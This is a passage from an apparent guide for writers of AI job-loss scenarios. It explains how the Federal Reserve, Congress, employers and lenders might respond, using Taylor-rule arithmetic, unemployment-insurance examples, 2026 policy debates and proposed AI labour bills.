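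The second scenario is ambiguous. If unemployment is above its natural rate, there is slack and the Fed has a reason to cut rates. But Warsh blamed the rise partly on labour market frictions, such as displaced workers lacking the skills for the available jobs. Economists usually count such unemployment as part of the natural rate, so that part of the rise would not add slack.

The response to a crash depends on how high inflation is at the time. Suppose share prices collapse while inflation is still 3.5 per cent, unemployment rises to two points above its natural rate, and the neutral real rate is 1 per cent. The rule gives 3.9 per cent, about where the Fed's rate already was when Warsh spoke. It gives 1.6 per cent only once inflation has fallen back to 2 per cent. The Fed might well cut sooner if it expected inflation to fall, but a writer should not assume deep cuts in the first month.

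### The 2026 rate debate

Expectations for the Fed's interest rate reversed within a year. The Fed cut its rate three times in late 2025. According to investingLive (2026), the Fed governor Christopher Waller voted against leaving the rate unchanged in January 2026 because he wanted another cut, arguing that underlying demand was weakening. In late February, CPA Practice Advisor's *Cook Says Fed May Not Be Able to Counter AI-Driven Job Loss* reported that investors expected no further cut until at least the middle of the year. In September the Fed raised its rate to between 3.75 and 4 per cent.

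The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026) for September give the figures behind that decision. Staff estimated that core inflation, which excludes energy and many foods, was 3.4 per cent in August, and unemployment was 4.1 per cent. With a neutral real rate of 1 per cent and a natural unemployment rate of 4.2 per cent, the Taylor rule gives 5.2 per cent. Government statisticians were about to change how they calculate the inflation index, and under the new method core inflation was 3.2 per cent, which lowers the result to 4.9 per cent. Both results are higher than the rate the Fed had set.

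Staff attributed the increase in inflation mostly to tariffs, energy and other costs that geopolitical conflict had pushed up, and more expensive technology goods associated with the AI buildout. Almazora (2026) reported in *Fed officials flag AI boom as inflation driver before October vote* that by mid-October officials were increasingly treating the AI investment boom as a lasting source of inflation.

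The Fed left the rate unchanged at its October meeting. In *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement*, Warsh (2026) described conditions for jobs as "quite positive" but said that inflation was too high. Waiting was "a close call", according to the minutes as quoted by Rogers (2026) in *The Fed came close to an October rate hike, FOMC minutes show*. Lisa Cook and Cleveland Fed president Beth Hammack voted to raise the rate immediately.

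*'Anyone forecasting 2027 is forecasting data centers'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the passage on AI from those minutes. Many officials observed that demand linked to the buildout was straining supply and raising the prices of consumer technology, and several said that the pressure was spreading to other industries. Most officials also blamed energy prices, and most feared that inflation could persist even after the effects of energy, tariffs and AI had faded. The episode shows that the Fed may raise rates during an AI boom, but it doesn't show that AI alone would cause the Fed to do so.

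By mid-November Fed officials disagreed mostly about how fast to raise rates. Waller thought the Fed should consider a half-point rise in December, twice the usual size. John Williams, president of the New York Fed, saw no need for "dramatic action". Alberto Musalem of the St. Louis Fed expected several increases before the spring of 2027. At the end of the month traders were still betting on a rise at the 8–9 December meeting, according to *US Fed enters quiet period as policymakers see inflation broadening* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

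Waller went from wanting a rate cut to considering a double rise in ten months. He may have followed the same reaction function throughout, since hiring had picked up and inflation had risen. Labelling officials as supporters or opponents of low rates is therefore a poor way to predict their votes in a scenario.

The chair's opinions can mislead too. Warsh has long argued that AI could make the economy more efficient and hold inflation down, which could allow lower rates (AP, 2026). But he has one vote among 12, and the first rate rise in three years came under his leadership. He may still be right about the longer run, because data centres add to demand while companies build them, and the extra output that could lower prices comes later.

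It is also unclear how well higher rates would work against this kind of inflation. Paul Donovan, chief economist at UBS Global Wealth Management, called AI-related demand "largely beyond the Fed's reach". He said that to offset it, the Fed would need to push the parts of the economy that do respond to rates close to recession. Those parts include people with mortgages and car loans, and small firms that borrow to pay wages. Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo estimated that AI investment had accounted for about 65 per cent of recent US growth, or somewhat less after subtracting imported equipment.

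Donovan's point probably holds for companies that pay for data centres out of profits. Others borrow heavily, and according to the September minutes, investors were demanding a relatively high return on the debt that finances AI infrastructure. In a scenario, a rate rise should slow house building first and data centre construction later, starting with the most indebted data centre companies.

### What rate cuts cannot cure

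Several Fed governors have doubted that rate cuts could do much for workers who lose their jobs to AI. Barr said that monetary policy can address a cyclical downturn but not the structural factors that determine long-run employment. He concluded that the AI boom was "unlikely to be a reason for lowering policy rates". Cook suggested that education and workforce policies might suit the problem better. According to American Banker's *Waller*, Waller told a conference that policymakers "must let the disruption occur", though he was discussing rules for AI, not interest rates.

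In the earlier example of a slump, unemployment is 8.2 per cent and the rule gives an interest rate of −2.4 per cent. Suppose instead that the natural rate of unemployment has also risen to 8.2 per cent, because the displaced workers' skills no longer match the jobs on offer. The output gap is then zero. With inflation at 2 per cent and a neutral real rate of 1.5 per cent, the rule gives 3.5 per cent, and cutting the interest rate to zero would mostly push up prices.

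Others reply that governments can always end a shortage of demand. Tyler Cowen and Alex Armlovich made this argument about the Citrini memo, and Bernanke made a general version of it in 2002, when he was a Fed governor. A government that issues its own currency can create money and spend it or give it to households. If it could do this without limit and prices never rose, it could pay for everything it wanted without collecting taxes. That is absurd, so at some point the extra spending must push prices up. The shortage of demand would have ended long before then.

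The argument is sound about total spending, but it doesn't show that employers will hire people when an AI system does the same work for less. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how much of the unemployment would be structural. Inflation offers a test, because unemployment caused by weak spending should come with falling inflation.

The decade after the financial crisis gives some support to the optimists. Narayana Kocherlakota, then president of the Minneapolis Fed, argued in 2010 that much of the unemployment left by the crisis was structural and that the Fed could do little about it. He later changed his mind. Unemployment fell from 10 per cent in 2009 to 3.5 per cent in 2019, and inflation was below target for most of that time. The comparison is imperfect, because no technology in that decade could do as wide a range of office work as the AI in these scenarios.

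A writer can choose a middle case in which half of the four-point rise in unemployment is structural, which puts the natural rate at 6.2 per cent. The output gap is then −2.8 per cent and inflation falls to 1.3 per cent. With a neutral real rate of 1 per cent, the rule gives a policy rate of about 0.6 per cent. The Fed should cut rates sharply, but unemployment will still be 6.2 per cent after the cuts have taken full effect.

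### Why officials wait

Officials have to infer the natural rate of unemployment, potential output and the neutral interest rate from inflation and employment, and they often get them right only long afterwards. Barr said it could be hard to tell in real time whether a change was structural or part of the business cycle, and that some parts of the labour market might change structurally while others did not.

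Suppose unemployment rises from 4.2 to 5.2 per cent. The rule lowers the interest rate from 3 to 1.8 per cent if weak spending is the cause, but leaves it at 3 if the rise is structural. Officials could wait to see whether inflation falls, but on the earlier assumptions it would fall by only 0.35 points, and a rise in oil or chip prices could easily hide a change that small. Officials might need several quarters of data to be confident of the cause, and the layoffs would continue in the meantime.

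If a central bank misjudges the neutral rate, it will set interest rates too high or too low. Barr raised his own long-run estimate modestly in 2025 because of higher productivity. He explained that AI investment increases the demand for capital and that households expecting higher wages may save less. According to Newsquawk's *Fed Governor Waller says there are reasons including AI*, Waller also thinks the neutral rate is likely to rise with productivity. Cook says the neutral rate may be higher now than before the pandemic, but that this could reverse once the productivity gains arrive or if income shifts towards well-off consumers. An official who recognised the rise but missed the reversal would keep rates too high in a slump.

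The Fed has made large errors of this kind. The economist Athanasios Orphanides found that officials in the 1970s believed the economy had far more slack than it did, partly because they were slow to notice that productivity growth had fallen. They kept rates too low and inflation rose. If officials are equally slow to notice that AI has raised productivity growth, they could make the opposite mistake and keep rates high while capacity lies idle.

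This uncertainty gives a writer a legitimate reason to delay the Fed's response, one the Citrini memo never used. The writer needs to specify how long the delay lasts and what ends it. For example, the committee might hold its rate for three quarters because it believes the job losses are structural, then cut quickly when inflation drops below 1 per cent. Comparing this with a second version, in which officials judge correctly from the start, would show how much harm the delay did.

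The Fed's effect on the economy also depends on what investors expect it to do next. Waller complained that, without more guidance, investors could not know whether a rate rise in December would lead to another in January. If they expected more rises, market interest rates would go up in advance, tightening credit before the Fed acted again. Warsh avoids such guidance because he thinks it commits the Fed to a preset path. A scenario set during his term should let investors sometimes guess wrong about the Fed's next move.

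### Errors to look for in a draft

| Error | How it shows in a draft |
|---|---|
| Assuming that bad news means a rate cut | The writer gives unemployment for every quarter but never gives inflation |
| Ignoring real interest rates | The Fed "eases" by one point while inflation falls by two, so borrowing becomes dearer in real terms |
| Giving officials tomorrow's data | The Fed cuts in the same week as the layoffs |
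| Keeping the neutral rate fixed | The rule uses 1 per cent before, during and after an investment boom |
| Treating zero as the end of policy | The rate reaches zero and nobody mentions the Fed again |
| Confusing the chair with the committee | The Fed cuts because the chair believes that AI lowers inflation |
| Lending to insolvent firms | An emergency loan saves a company that has lost its customers to AI |
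| Counting the cut twice | The writer copies unemployment from a past recession or a bank stress test, then lowers it to allow for a rate cut |

Most of these errors are easy to spot if the writer lists inflation, unemployment, the natural rate of unemployment, the neutral rate and the policy rate for each quarter. A scenario in which the Fed does nothing can pass this check. If inflation is at 4 per cent, officials may have good reason to leave rates alone while unemployment rises, but the writer has to explain why officials haven't cut rates if inflation is at 1 per cent and the policy rate is still at 3.

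## Writing the legislature's economic response

A scenario writer modelling the legislature's response to job losses should first estimate the automatic stabilisers, which begin with the first layoffs, and then decide what Congress adds through new laws.

### What existing law absorbs

Economists measure automatic stabilisers by the share of a fall in earnings that taxes and benefits keep from reaching households:

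share absorbed = 1 − (fall in disposable income ÷ fall in income before taxes and benefits)

Dolls, Fuest and Peichl (2012), in *Automatic stabilizers and economic crisis*, estimated that the US tax and benefit system absorbs 34 per cent of the income lost when unemployment rises, compared with 47 per cent in the EU. If every household instead loses the same percentage of its income, the figures are closer, at 32 and 38 per cent. Most of the European advantage therefore comes from what governments pay people who lose their jobs.

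If Americans lost $100 billion in wages to unemployment, they would have about $66 billion less to spend, because automatic stabilisers (lower taxes and higher benefits) would make up the rest. Some people would have kept spending from their savings without that help, so the stabilisers have a smaller effect on demand than on income. Dolls and his co-authors estimate the effect on demand at up to 20 per cent of the shock in the US and up to 30 per cent in the EU.

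These estimates rest on the tax and benefit rules of the 2000s, and new laws can change the result quickly. Dolls, Fuest and colleagues later counted legislated changes as well in *Fiscal Consolidation and Automatic Stabilization*. In the euro zone, the share absorbed fell from 48 per cent in 2008 to 24 per cent in 2011, as policy became much more restrictive. In some of the worst-hit countries, the share was negative in some years, so taxes and benefits made the fall in incomes larger. A range of possible responses should therefore include a legislature that deepens the fall in incomes.

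Legislatures don't reliably make up for weak stabilisers either. In a working-paper version of the first study, Dolls, Fuest and Peichl (2010) found no evidence that countries with weak stabilisers passed larger stimulus programmes. To check a US scenario against past recessions, a writer can use the Congressional Budget Office's *Effects of Automatic Stabilizers on the Federal Budget*, which separates automatic from other changes in the deficit going back to 1974.

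### When the benefits run out

Most states pay unemployment insurance for up to 26 weeks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Insurance*. States also cap the weekly amount. California pays roughly half of a worker's old wage, up to $450 a week. Someone who earned $40,000 a year gets about $385 a week, but the manager in the Citrini memo, who earned $180,000, gets $450, or 13 per cent of their old wage.

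The table follows both workers through two years without a job. It assumes they are single and live in California, and it counts only federal taxes and unemployment benefits.

| | Earned $180,000 | Earned $40,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly take-home pay before the layoff | $134,000 | $34,000 |
| Benefits in the first year | $11,700 | $10,000 |
| Share of lost pay absorbed, first year | 32% | 39% |
| Fall in take-home income, first year | 91% | 71% |
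| Share of lost pay absorbed, second year | 25% | 14% |
| Fall in take-home income, second year | 100% | 100% |

In the second year, the manager has no income, yet the system still "absorbs" a quarter of the lost pay, all of it tax the manager no longer owes. A writer who applies the 34 per cent estimate to a permanent loss of well-paid jobs could therefore get the national total roughly right and still miss the mortgage defaults.

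The federal–state Extended Benefits programme provides up to 13 or 20 extra weeks of unemployment benefits when a state's unemployment is high enough, but one of its triggers suits a recession better than a permanent loss of jobs. According to Senator Bennet's (2025) summary of a reform bill, the trigger requires the share of insured workers claiming benefits to be at least 20 per cent above its level in the same weeks of the previous two years. If that share jumps from 2 to 6 per cent and stays there, the state passes the test at first but fails it by the third year, when 6 per cent is no longer an increase. The calculation also leaves out people already on extended benefits, so the measured rate can fall because unemployed people have used up their regular benefits. States can adopt other triggers, and the writer should check which ones apply.

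People who have never had a job usually can't claim unemployment insurance. At a Senate hearing in July 2026, Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center said that the data on young workers in the fields most exposed to AI fitted slower hiring better than layoffs, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026). If AI's main effect is that firms hire fewer graduates, unemployment insurance will cushion very little of the loss.

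### How long Congress takes

Congress has passed very large economic measures within weeks, though it took much longer in 2009.

| Measure | Starting event | Law signed | Lag | First money | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank rescue | Lehman Brothers fails, 15 September 2008 | 3 October 2008 | 18 days | Banks receive capital on 28 October | $700 billion |
| Stimulus | The same | 17 February 2009 | 5 months | Workers see a tax cut in their pay by April | $787 billion |
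| CARES Act | President declares an emergency, 13 March 2020 | 27 March 2020 | 14 days | Households receive payments in mid-April | About $2.2 trillion |

The lags depend on the starting event. The recession that the 2009 stimulus addressed began in December 2007, 14 months before the stimulus passed, and a new president and Congress took office in between. A writer should state the starting event and count the time until money arrives as well as the time until the vote. When the stimulus passed, CBO expected less than a quarter of its effect on the deficit to come by the end of September 2009.

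The House of Representatives rejected the bank rescue on 29 September 2008 by 228 votes to 205. The Dow Jones index fell 778 points that day. The Senate then added tax breaks and higher limits on deposit insurance, and the House passed the new version four days after the first vote, with 58 more votes in favour than before. A scenario can reasonably include a failed vote, but it should also show how markets and legislators react to it.

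Congress also designs programmes around what agencies can deliver. In the CARES Act it added a flat $600 a week to unemployment benefits, partly because many state computer systems could not calculate a percentage of each worker's old wage. As a result, many low-paid workers received more in benefits than they had earned at work. If a scenario has each displaced worker receiving 80 per cent of their former salary one month after the vote, its writer needs to explain how states would calculate the payments.

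Sometimes the executive can act without a new vote. The Senate blocked a rescue of the carmakers on 11 December 2008, and eight days later President Bush announced $17.4 billion in loans to General Motors and Chrysler from money Congress had approved for banks. A writer should therefore list the unspent money and emergency powers available before concluding that a deadlocked Congress means no response.

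### The slow response to import competition

Job losses from Chinese imports brought a much weaker response. Imports grew quickly after China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001. *The China Syndrome* (2013), by the economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson, compared local areas and attributed about a quarter of the fall in US manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007 to Chinese competition.

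"The China Syndrome", a 2013 paper on US local labour markets, found that where exposure to Chinese imports grew by an extra $1,000 per worker over a decade, yearly wage income fell by about $549 per working-age adult. Government transfers rose by about $58 per resident, roughly a tenth as much. Most of the increase came from medical, retirement and disability benefits, and only about $3 came from unemployment benefits. Trade Adjustment Assistance, Congress's programme for workers displaced by imports, accounted for about 23 cents.

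Congress expanded Trade Adjustment Assistance in August 2002, eight months after China's entry, and again in 2009. The dates alone suggest a fairly prompt response, so a scenario needs to include amounts too. In 2021, the same three economists reported that employment in the most exposed areas was still depressed in 2019, almost a decade after the import shock had levelled off. Congress let the programme's authority to admit new groups of workers lapse in July 2022.

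The Citrini memo claims that legislators respond less to lasting losses than to temporary ones, and the import case supports this claim better than anything in the memo does. But the import shock came without a stock market crash like the one in the memo's scenario. In that scenario, Congress passes no statute for seven months after the crash, longer than either Congress took to pass one after Lehman failed.

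### What makes Congress act quickly

Financial panic probably helps Congress most in passing large, unpopular measures, such as the bank rescue. Congress can pass smaller measures without a panic. In January 2008, when the recession was barely a month old, President Bush asked for tax rebates, and less than four weeks later he signed a $152 billion package. Congress already had a template in the similar rebates of 2001.

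Visibility matters because members have to agree that there is an emergency. The day before the House approved the CARES Act, the government reported 3.3 million new unemployment claims in one week. By contrast, factories hurt by imports closed one at a time over years, and economists were still working out how many of the job losses to attribute to China long after they happened.

Concentrated losses can make legislators more or less likely to vote for aid. It helped the carmakers that they were few, famous and able to name the week they would run out of cash. Workers displaced by imports were clustered in towns that made furniture or clothing, so most members of Congress represented few of them, while shoppers everywhere enjoyed the lower prices. Blame also affects the vote. Waiters who lost work in the pandemic weren't blamed for it, but many voters in 2008 blamed bankers for the financial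 crisis, and some members were reluctant to be seen helping them.

An AI scenario can go either way on each of these points. Office workers live in many districts and tend to vote, which should help them. But if AI raises unemployment by a tenth of a percentage point a month while share prices keep rising, the situation looks more like job losses from imports than like March 2020. Employers, AI companies and economists would also argue about the cause. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* questions whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI, and most witnesses at the July hearing played down the danger of mass unemployment.

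These few cases differ in too many ways to show how much each factor matters. But they are enough that a writer should justify having a legislature pass a statute in two weeks during a slow decline, or deadlock for a year after a crash.

### How the tax base shrinks

A shift from wages to profits reduces federal revenue even if total income stays the same. In the 2025 fiscal year, individual income taxes raised about 51 per cent of federal revenue, payroll taxes 33 per cent and the corporate income tax 9 per cent. Some individual income tax is collected on investment and business income, but most is collected on wages.

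Suppose that the government collects 25 cents of each extra dollar of wages and 15 cents of each extra dollar of profits. In the Citrini memo, labour's share of output falls by ten points. The loss of revenue is then:

10 × (0.25 − 0.15) = 1 per cent of GDP

Federal revenue is about 17 per cent of GDP, so receipts fall by about 6 per cent. If the government collects only 5 cents of each dollar of profits, the loss doubles to 12 per cent, which is the shortfall in the memo. The lower rate is possible for a while, because firms can deduct the cost of much new equipment immediately and shareholders pay tax on gains only when they sell. But the memo also includes a recession, which would cut receipts further, so its figure fits the 15-cent assumption plus a recession better than the 5-cent one.

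Tariff revenue depends less directly on wages. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget reported that the Congressional Budget Office expected tariffs to raise $421 billion in 2027, up from $77 billion in 2024, but that projection was made before the Supreme Court ruled against many of the tariffs.

The federal government can borrow to cover a shortfall, but nearly all states have to balance their operating budgets. In a slump they cut spending or raise taxes unless Congress sends them money, as it did in the 2009 stimulus. A scenario that covers only the federal government leaves out these cuts, which make the slump worse and happen without any new federal decision. Payroll taxes fund Social Security, so a long shift in income from wages to profits would make its trust funds run out sooner.

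### Bills on AI job loss

GovAI counted six bills in Congress on AI and jobs between March 2025 and March 2026, mostly about collecting data and supporting training. It doubted that the proposed pilots, grants and tax credits could grow quickly enough if job losses came faster than in past technological changes. One of the six, the bipartisan AI Workforce PREPARE Act, would require employers to disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff.

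In the summer of 2026, members of Congress started proposing large amounts of spending and new taxes. Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026) covers the bills from Senators Mark Kelly and Bernie Sanders. Representative Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) and Senator Warner's *National Workforce Transition Fund Act* (2026) propose two others. The Senate Finance Committee's *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026) contains the most detailed plan for unemployment benefits, from Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on that tax-writing committee.

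| Sponsor and date | Source of money | What workers would get | Support when announced or reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders, June | One-time tax on larger AI companies, paid in shares, giving the government a 50 per cent stake | Dividends and public services | No co-sponsors |
| Warner, July | A charge linked to AI infrastructure, not to AI use | A temporary fund for workers changing jobs | Not reported |
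| Casar, August | Tax on AI companies' tokens (units of text processed) or sales | Jobs in building, care and other public work | Two co-sponsors |
| Kelly, September | Taxes on digital advertising, AI use and excess profits, after a $30 billion start from the Treasury | At least 75 per cent of wages for 26 weeks, plus job programmes | No co-sponsors |
| Wyden, October | Separate tax package for data centres | Higher and longer unemployment benefits, retraining support and an allowance for gig workers | Three co-sponsors, including the Senate Democratic leader |

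Congress had passed none of these by late October 2026. Wyden's plan was at an early stage, and its status was unclear. Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*, reported that the senators had introduced it, while the Senate Finance Committee called it draft legislation in *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026). Any bill that Congress doesn't pass by 3 January 2027, when its current term ends, has to start again.

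Failed bills can still matter in a scenario because Congress can copy them in an emergency. Wyden has worked on this bill for years. The Senate Finance Committee (2023) described a forerunner that also required 26 weeks of benefits at 75 per cent of wages, and he introduced another version in July 2025.

Well-paid workers would get less than 75 per cent of their pay under the bill, because a state's cap on benefits would still apply. The cap would have to be at least two thirds of the state's average wage. If the average is $1,700 a week, the cap would be at least $1,133 a week, or about a third of the manager's $180,000 salary. Blake reports that benefits could last 52 weeks once unemployment reaches 8.5 per cent. The manager could then collect about $59,000, five times what California pays now.

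States would have until January 2028 to adopt the new minimum benefits. In the memo's timeline that is two months after the crash, so even a law passed in 2026 might not raise benefits in time for the first wave of layoffs.

Casar's bill includes its own reaction function. According to PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary on a bill-tracking site, the tax starts at 2 per cent of the value of tokens or 3 per cent of sales, whichever raises more. The rates rise once unemployment, counting people who have given up looking for work, passes 5 per cent, so Congress would not need to vote again as job losses grew. Higher taxes in a slump usually weaken demand, but this one would fall on AI companies and pay for jobs, so the net effect would probably be positive as long as those companies stayed profitable. If they were collapsing, the tax would raise little money just when the jobs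 programme needed it.

### Writing a range of dates and sizes

A writer can set out several possible responses and give each a probability for the kind of crisis in the story. A single guess, such as "Congress passes a package in the spring", does not show how much depends on the date. In this invented example, time is measured from when unemployment passes 7 per cent, and sizes are annual, as a share of GDP.

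| Response | Money starts | Size | Chance after a market crash | Chance if jobs disappear slowly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large emergency package | Month 2 | 6% | 50% | 5% |
| Negotiated stimulus | Month 7 | 3% | 30% | 20% |
| Longer unemployment benefits only | Month 9 | 0.5% | 15% | 35% |
| Nothing new within a year | – | 0 | 5% | 40% |

The large package pays out for ten of the first 12 months, so it delivers 5 per cent of GDP in the first year. The negotiated stimulus delivers 1.25 per cent, and longer benefits deliver only about 0.1 per cent. The probability-weighted average is 2.9 per cent of GDP after a crash and 0.5 per cent if jobs disappear slowly.

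The averages help compare the two kinds of crisis, but the writer should not use either as the response in the story. After a crash, Congress most likely delivers either far more than 2.9 per cent in the first year or less than half that. The chance that any new money has arrived by month six is 50 per cent after a crash and 5 per cent in the slow decline. The Citrini memo's office workers can live on savings for two or three quarters, so a stimulus that starts in month seven would reach some of them in time and others too late. The writer should run at least those two cases separately.

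The probabilities are judgements, and a reader who disagrees can replace them. They should also change as the story develops. A failed vote that frightens investors makes the large package more likely, as it did in 2008, while a quick recovery in share prices makes it less likely. If the story is set in a period of high inflation or alarm about the national debt, the table should include another row for tax rises or spending cuts.

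Each response also needs an end date. The $600 weekly supplement expired at the end of July 2020, when unemployment was still above 10 per cent, and Congress did not pass a replacement, worth $300 a week, until late December. A writer who keeps emergency payments going until the slump ends usually assumes that Congress votes for them a second time.

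## Writing the responses of employers, lenders and investors

Employers determine how large a shock the Fed and Congress face. If firms replace a tenth of their staff over ten years, retirements and resignations can absorb most of the change, but if they do it in six months, a recession is likely.

A scenario needs to specify how fast firms adopt AI, whether they use it to cut staff or to produce more, how much of the savings they pass on in lower prices, what they do with the profit, and when lenders stop lending to them.

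### What automation does to jobs

*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) treats production as a range of tasks that either people or machines perform. New technology can then affect workers in three ways.

| Effect | What happens | Labour's share of output | Demand for labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | Machines take over tasks from people | Falls | Falls |
| Productivity | Cheaper production raises output | No direct change | Rises in the tasks people still do |
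| Reinstatement | Firms create new tasks that people do better | Rises | Rises |

The wage bill is output multiplied by labour's share of it. In the simplest version of the model, that share equals the proportion of tasks that people perform. Suppose output is $100 and people perform 60 per cent of the tasks, so wages come to $60. AI then takes over a tenth of their tasks, which lowers labour's share to 54 per cent. Output would have to grow by 11 per cent to keep wages at $60. If it grows by only 3 per cent, wages fall to about $55.60. If firms also create enough new tasks to raise labour's share to 58 per cent, wages recover to about $59.70.

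Automation can reduce the demand for labour when AI is only slightly cheaper than the workers it replaces, because the productivity gain is too small to offset the displacement. In the Citrini memo, by contrast, AI is so cheap that nearly all of a replaced manager's salary becomes a saving, and the writer has to say who gets it.

New tasks are the hardest of the three effects to predict. According to Acemoglu and Restrepo, about half of US employment growth between 1980 and 2015 was in occupations where job titles or tasks changed. They also estimate that displacement sped up and the creation of new tasks slowed over the last three decades of their data. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), labour's share settles at about 40 per cent if no new tasks appear and about 60 per cent if they balance automation. A writer who leaves out new tasks may therefore be removing a third of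 labour's share by assumption.

Whether a firm shrinks or grows depends on how much more its customers buy. If AI cuts the labour needed for each unit by 20 per cent, the firm keeps all its staff only if it sells 25 per cent more. If it lowers its price by 10 per cent, sales have to rise by 2.5 per cent for each 1 per cent off the price. Buyers of custom software might respond that strongly, but a company doesn't need more payroll processing just because the price falls.

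In a European Central Bank survey, firms making significant use of AI were more likely than non-users to expect higher turnover and more investment in fixed assets (ECB, 2026). This gives some support to expansion as a response to AI, but it doesn't show that AI caused the optimism, since growing firms may be quicker to try new technology.

### Where a dollar of saved wages goes

Suppose a firm replaces an employee and saves $1 in wages. Lower taxes and higher benefits make up about 34 cents of the employee's loss, by the US estimate in the previous section. If the employee spends 90 per cent of any change in income, spending falls by:

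(1 − 0.34) × 0.90 = 0.59

Total demand therefore holds up only if other people and firms spend at least 59 cents of the dollar. The table shows where the dollar goes in two markets. All amounts are invented and given in cents at the old prices.

| Where the dollar goes | Strong competition: amount | Strong competition: new spending | Weak competition: amount | Weak competition: new spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
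| Payment for AI | 30 | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| Lower prices | 30 | 27 | 10 | 9 |
| Tax on profit | 6 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| New investment by the firm | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Dividends | 16 | 3 | 33 | 7 |
| Cash or debt repayment | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 60 | 100 | 46 |

AI companies and their suppliers spend or invest two thirds of what they receive. Customers spend 90 per cent of what they save from lower prices, and shareholders spend 20 per cent of their dividends. The government uses the extra tax to borrow less, because Congress has not passed a new law.

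Demand just holds up when competition is strong, but falls 14 cents short when competition is weak. The firm could close the gap by investing 27 cents instead of 10 and paying smaller dividends, though few firms invest more when their customers are losing their jobs. Or Congress could close it by spending the 9 cents of tax and borrowing another 5.

The share that others must spend rises as benefits run out. For the Californian in the previous section who earned $40,000, it is 55 cents of each dollar in the first year without work and 77 cents in the second. Demand could therefore hold up for a year and then weaken, even if firms changed nothing.

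### The dispute over the layoff loop

In *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) objects that the Citrini memo "freezes the economy at step one". In the memo, companies cut staff and the staff spend less, but the scenario ends before prices adjust. When a software company loses revenue, its customers' costs fall. Income that moves from workers to owners also stays in the economy, because owners spend some of it and their savings finance investment, including the data centres in the memo.

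Albrecht also argues from comparative advantage. Suppose AI is 100 times better than people at coding and 10 times better at care work. The AI capacity needed to replace one hour of human care work could instead replace ten hours of human coding. A person who provides an hour of care gives up only one hour of coding, so people keep a comparative advantage in care work.

Two of these arguments prove less than they seem to. Every dollar of output is also a dollar of income even in a depression, so that identity can't show output will stay high. Comparative advantage means people can still do something useful, but it doesn't guarantee a wage that pays the mortgage, and Albrecht accepts that wages may fall. The argument about prices is stronger. In the table, lower prices account for most of the difference between the two markets.

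Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, show why firms might keep automating jobs even if they foresee that layoffs will reduce demand. In the paper's sample values, seven firms compete. If an employee costs $1 per task, AI does the task for 30 cents, so the firm saves 70 cents. The employee recovers 30 per cent of the lost income and spends half of any income on the industry's products. The industry therefore loses 35 cents of sales for each automated task, but the firm that automated it bears only a seventh of that loss, or 5 cents.

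Each firm keeps automating until fitting AI into one more task costs 65 cents. With these values, that happens at 65 per cent of tasks. All seven firms would make more profit if they stopped together at 35 per cent, but a firm that stopped alone would lose sales because of its rivals' layoffs and give up the savings from automating further.

The basic model assumes that owners spend none of their profit on the industry's products. In an extension, the problem disappears if they spend enough of the saving:

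share owners must spend = lost sales ÷ net saving = 0.35 ÷ 0.70 = one half

If AI cost 80 cents instead of 30, the saving would be only 20 cents and owners would have to spend 175 per cent of it, which is impossible. AI is most dangerous when it is barely cheaper than people, as in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model.

The model covers a single industry and has no central bank. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that looking at one industry understates the harm, because laid-off workers buy less from every industry. It can also overstate the harm, because owners and AI suppliers may spend their money elsewhere. They acknowledge that job losses have not reached the scale their model needs. They suggest that mass layoffs with falling profits would be a sign of the trap, because cutting costs normally raises profits.

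In the model, a tax on each automated task slows automation, but a tax on profits does not, because the choice that maximises profit before tax also maximises it after tax. By that logic, Representative Casar's proposed tax on AI tokens could slow adoption, while the excess-profits tax in Senator Kelly's plan would mainly raise money.

Whether the loop stops depends on how much firms cut wages when their sales fall. A firm that has lost sales has no saving to pass on, so each further dollar it cuts from wages reduces spending by the full 59 cents. The loop would continue without shrinking only if firms cut about $1.70 of wages for every dollar of lost sales. If they instead cut wages in proportion to sales, by 56 cents per dollar lost (the memo's starting figure for labour's share), the 14-cent shortfall in the weakly competitive market grows to about 21 cents and stops there, ignoring the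 smaller effect of lost profits.

### When lenders tighten credit

Firms are most likely to cut spending by more than they have lost in sales when they can't borrow. Suppose a software company earns $100 million a year before interest and owes $625 million at a floating rate of 8 per cent. It pays $50 million a year in interest, and its loan agreement requires earnings of at least 1.5 times interest.

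| | Earnings | Interest | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $100m | $50m | 2.0 |
| Customers leave for AI | $80m | $50m | 1.6 |
| Interest rate rises to 10 per cent | $100m | $62.5m | 1.6 |
| Both | $80m | $62.5m | 1.3 |

The company survives either shock alone but breaches its loan agreement if both happen. Its lenders can then waive the rule, charge more or demand repayment. The date of a credit squeeze therefore depends partly on what the writer assumed about the central bank.

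After generative AI arrived, European banks rated firms in exposed industries as slightly less likely to default, rather than retreating from those industries. *Headwind or tailwind?* (Buchetti, Eufinger and colleagues, 2026) studied banks' own estimates of the chance that private firms in Germany, France, Italy and Spain would default. A large rise in public attention to AI (one standard deviation) was associated with estimates about 5 per cent lower for firms in the most exposed industries, so a 2 per cent chance of default would become 1.9 per cent. The estimates fell by about 7 per cent for firms that used relatively little labour and 3 per cent for those that used more.

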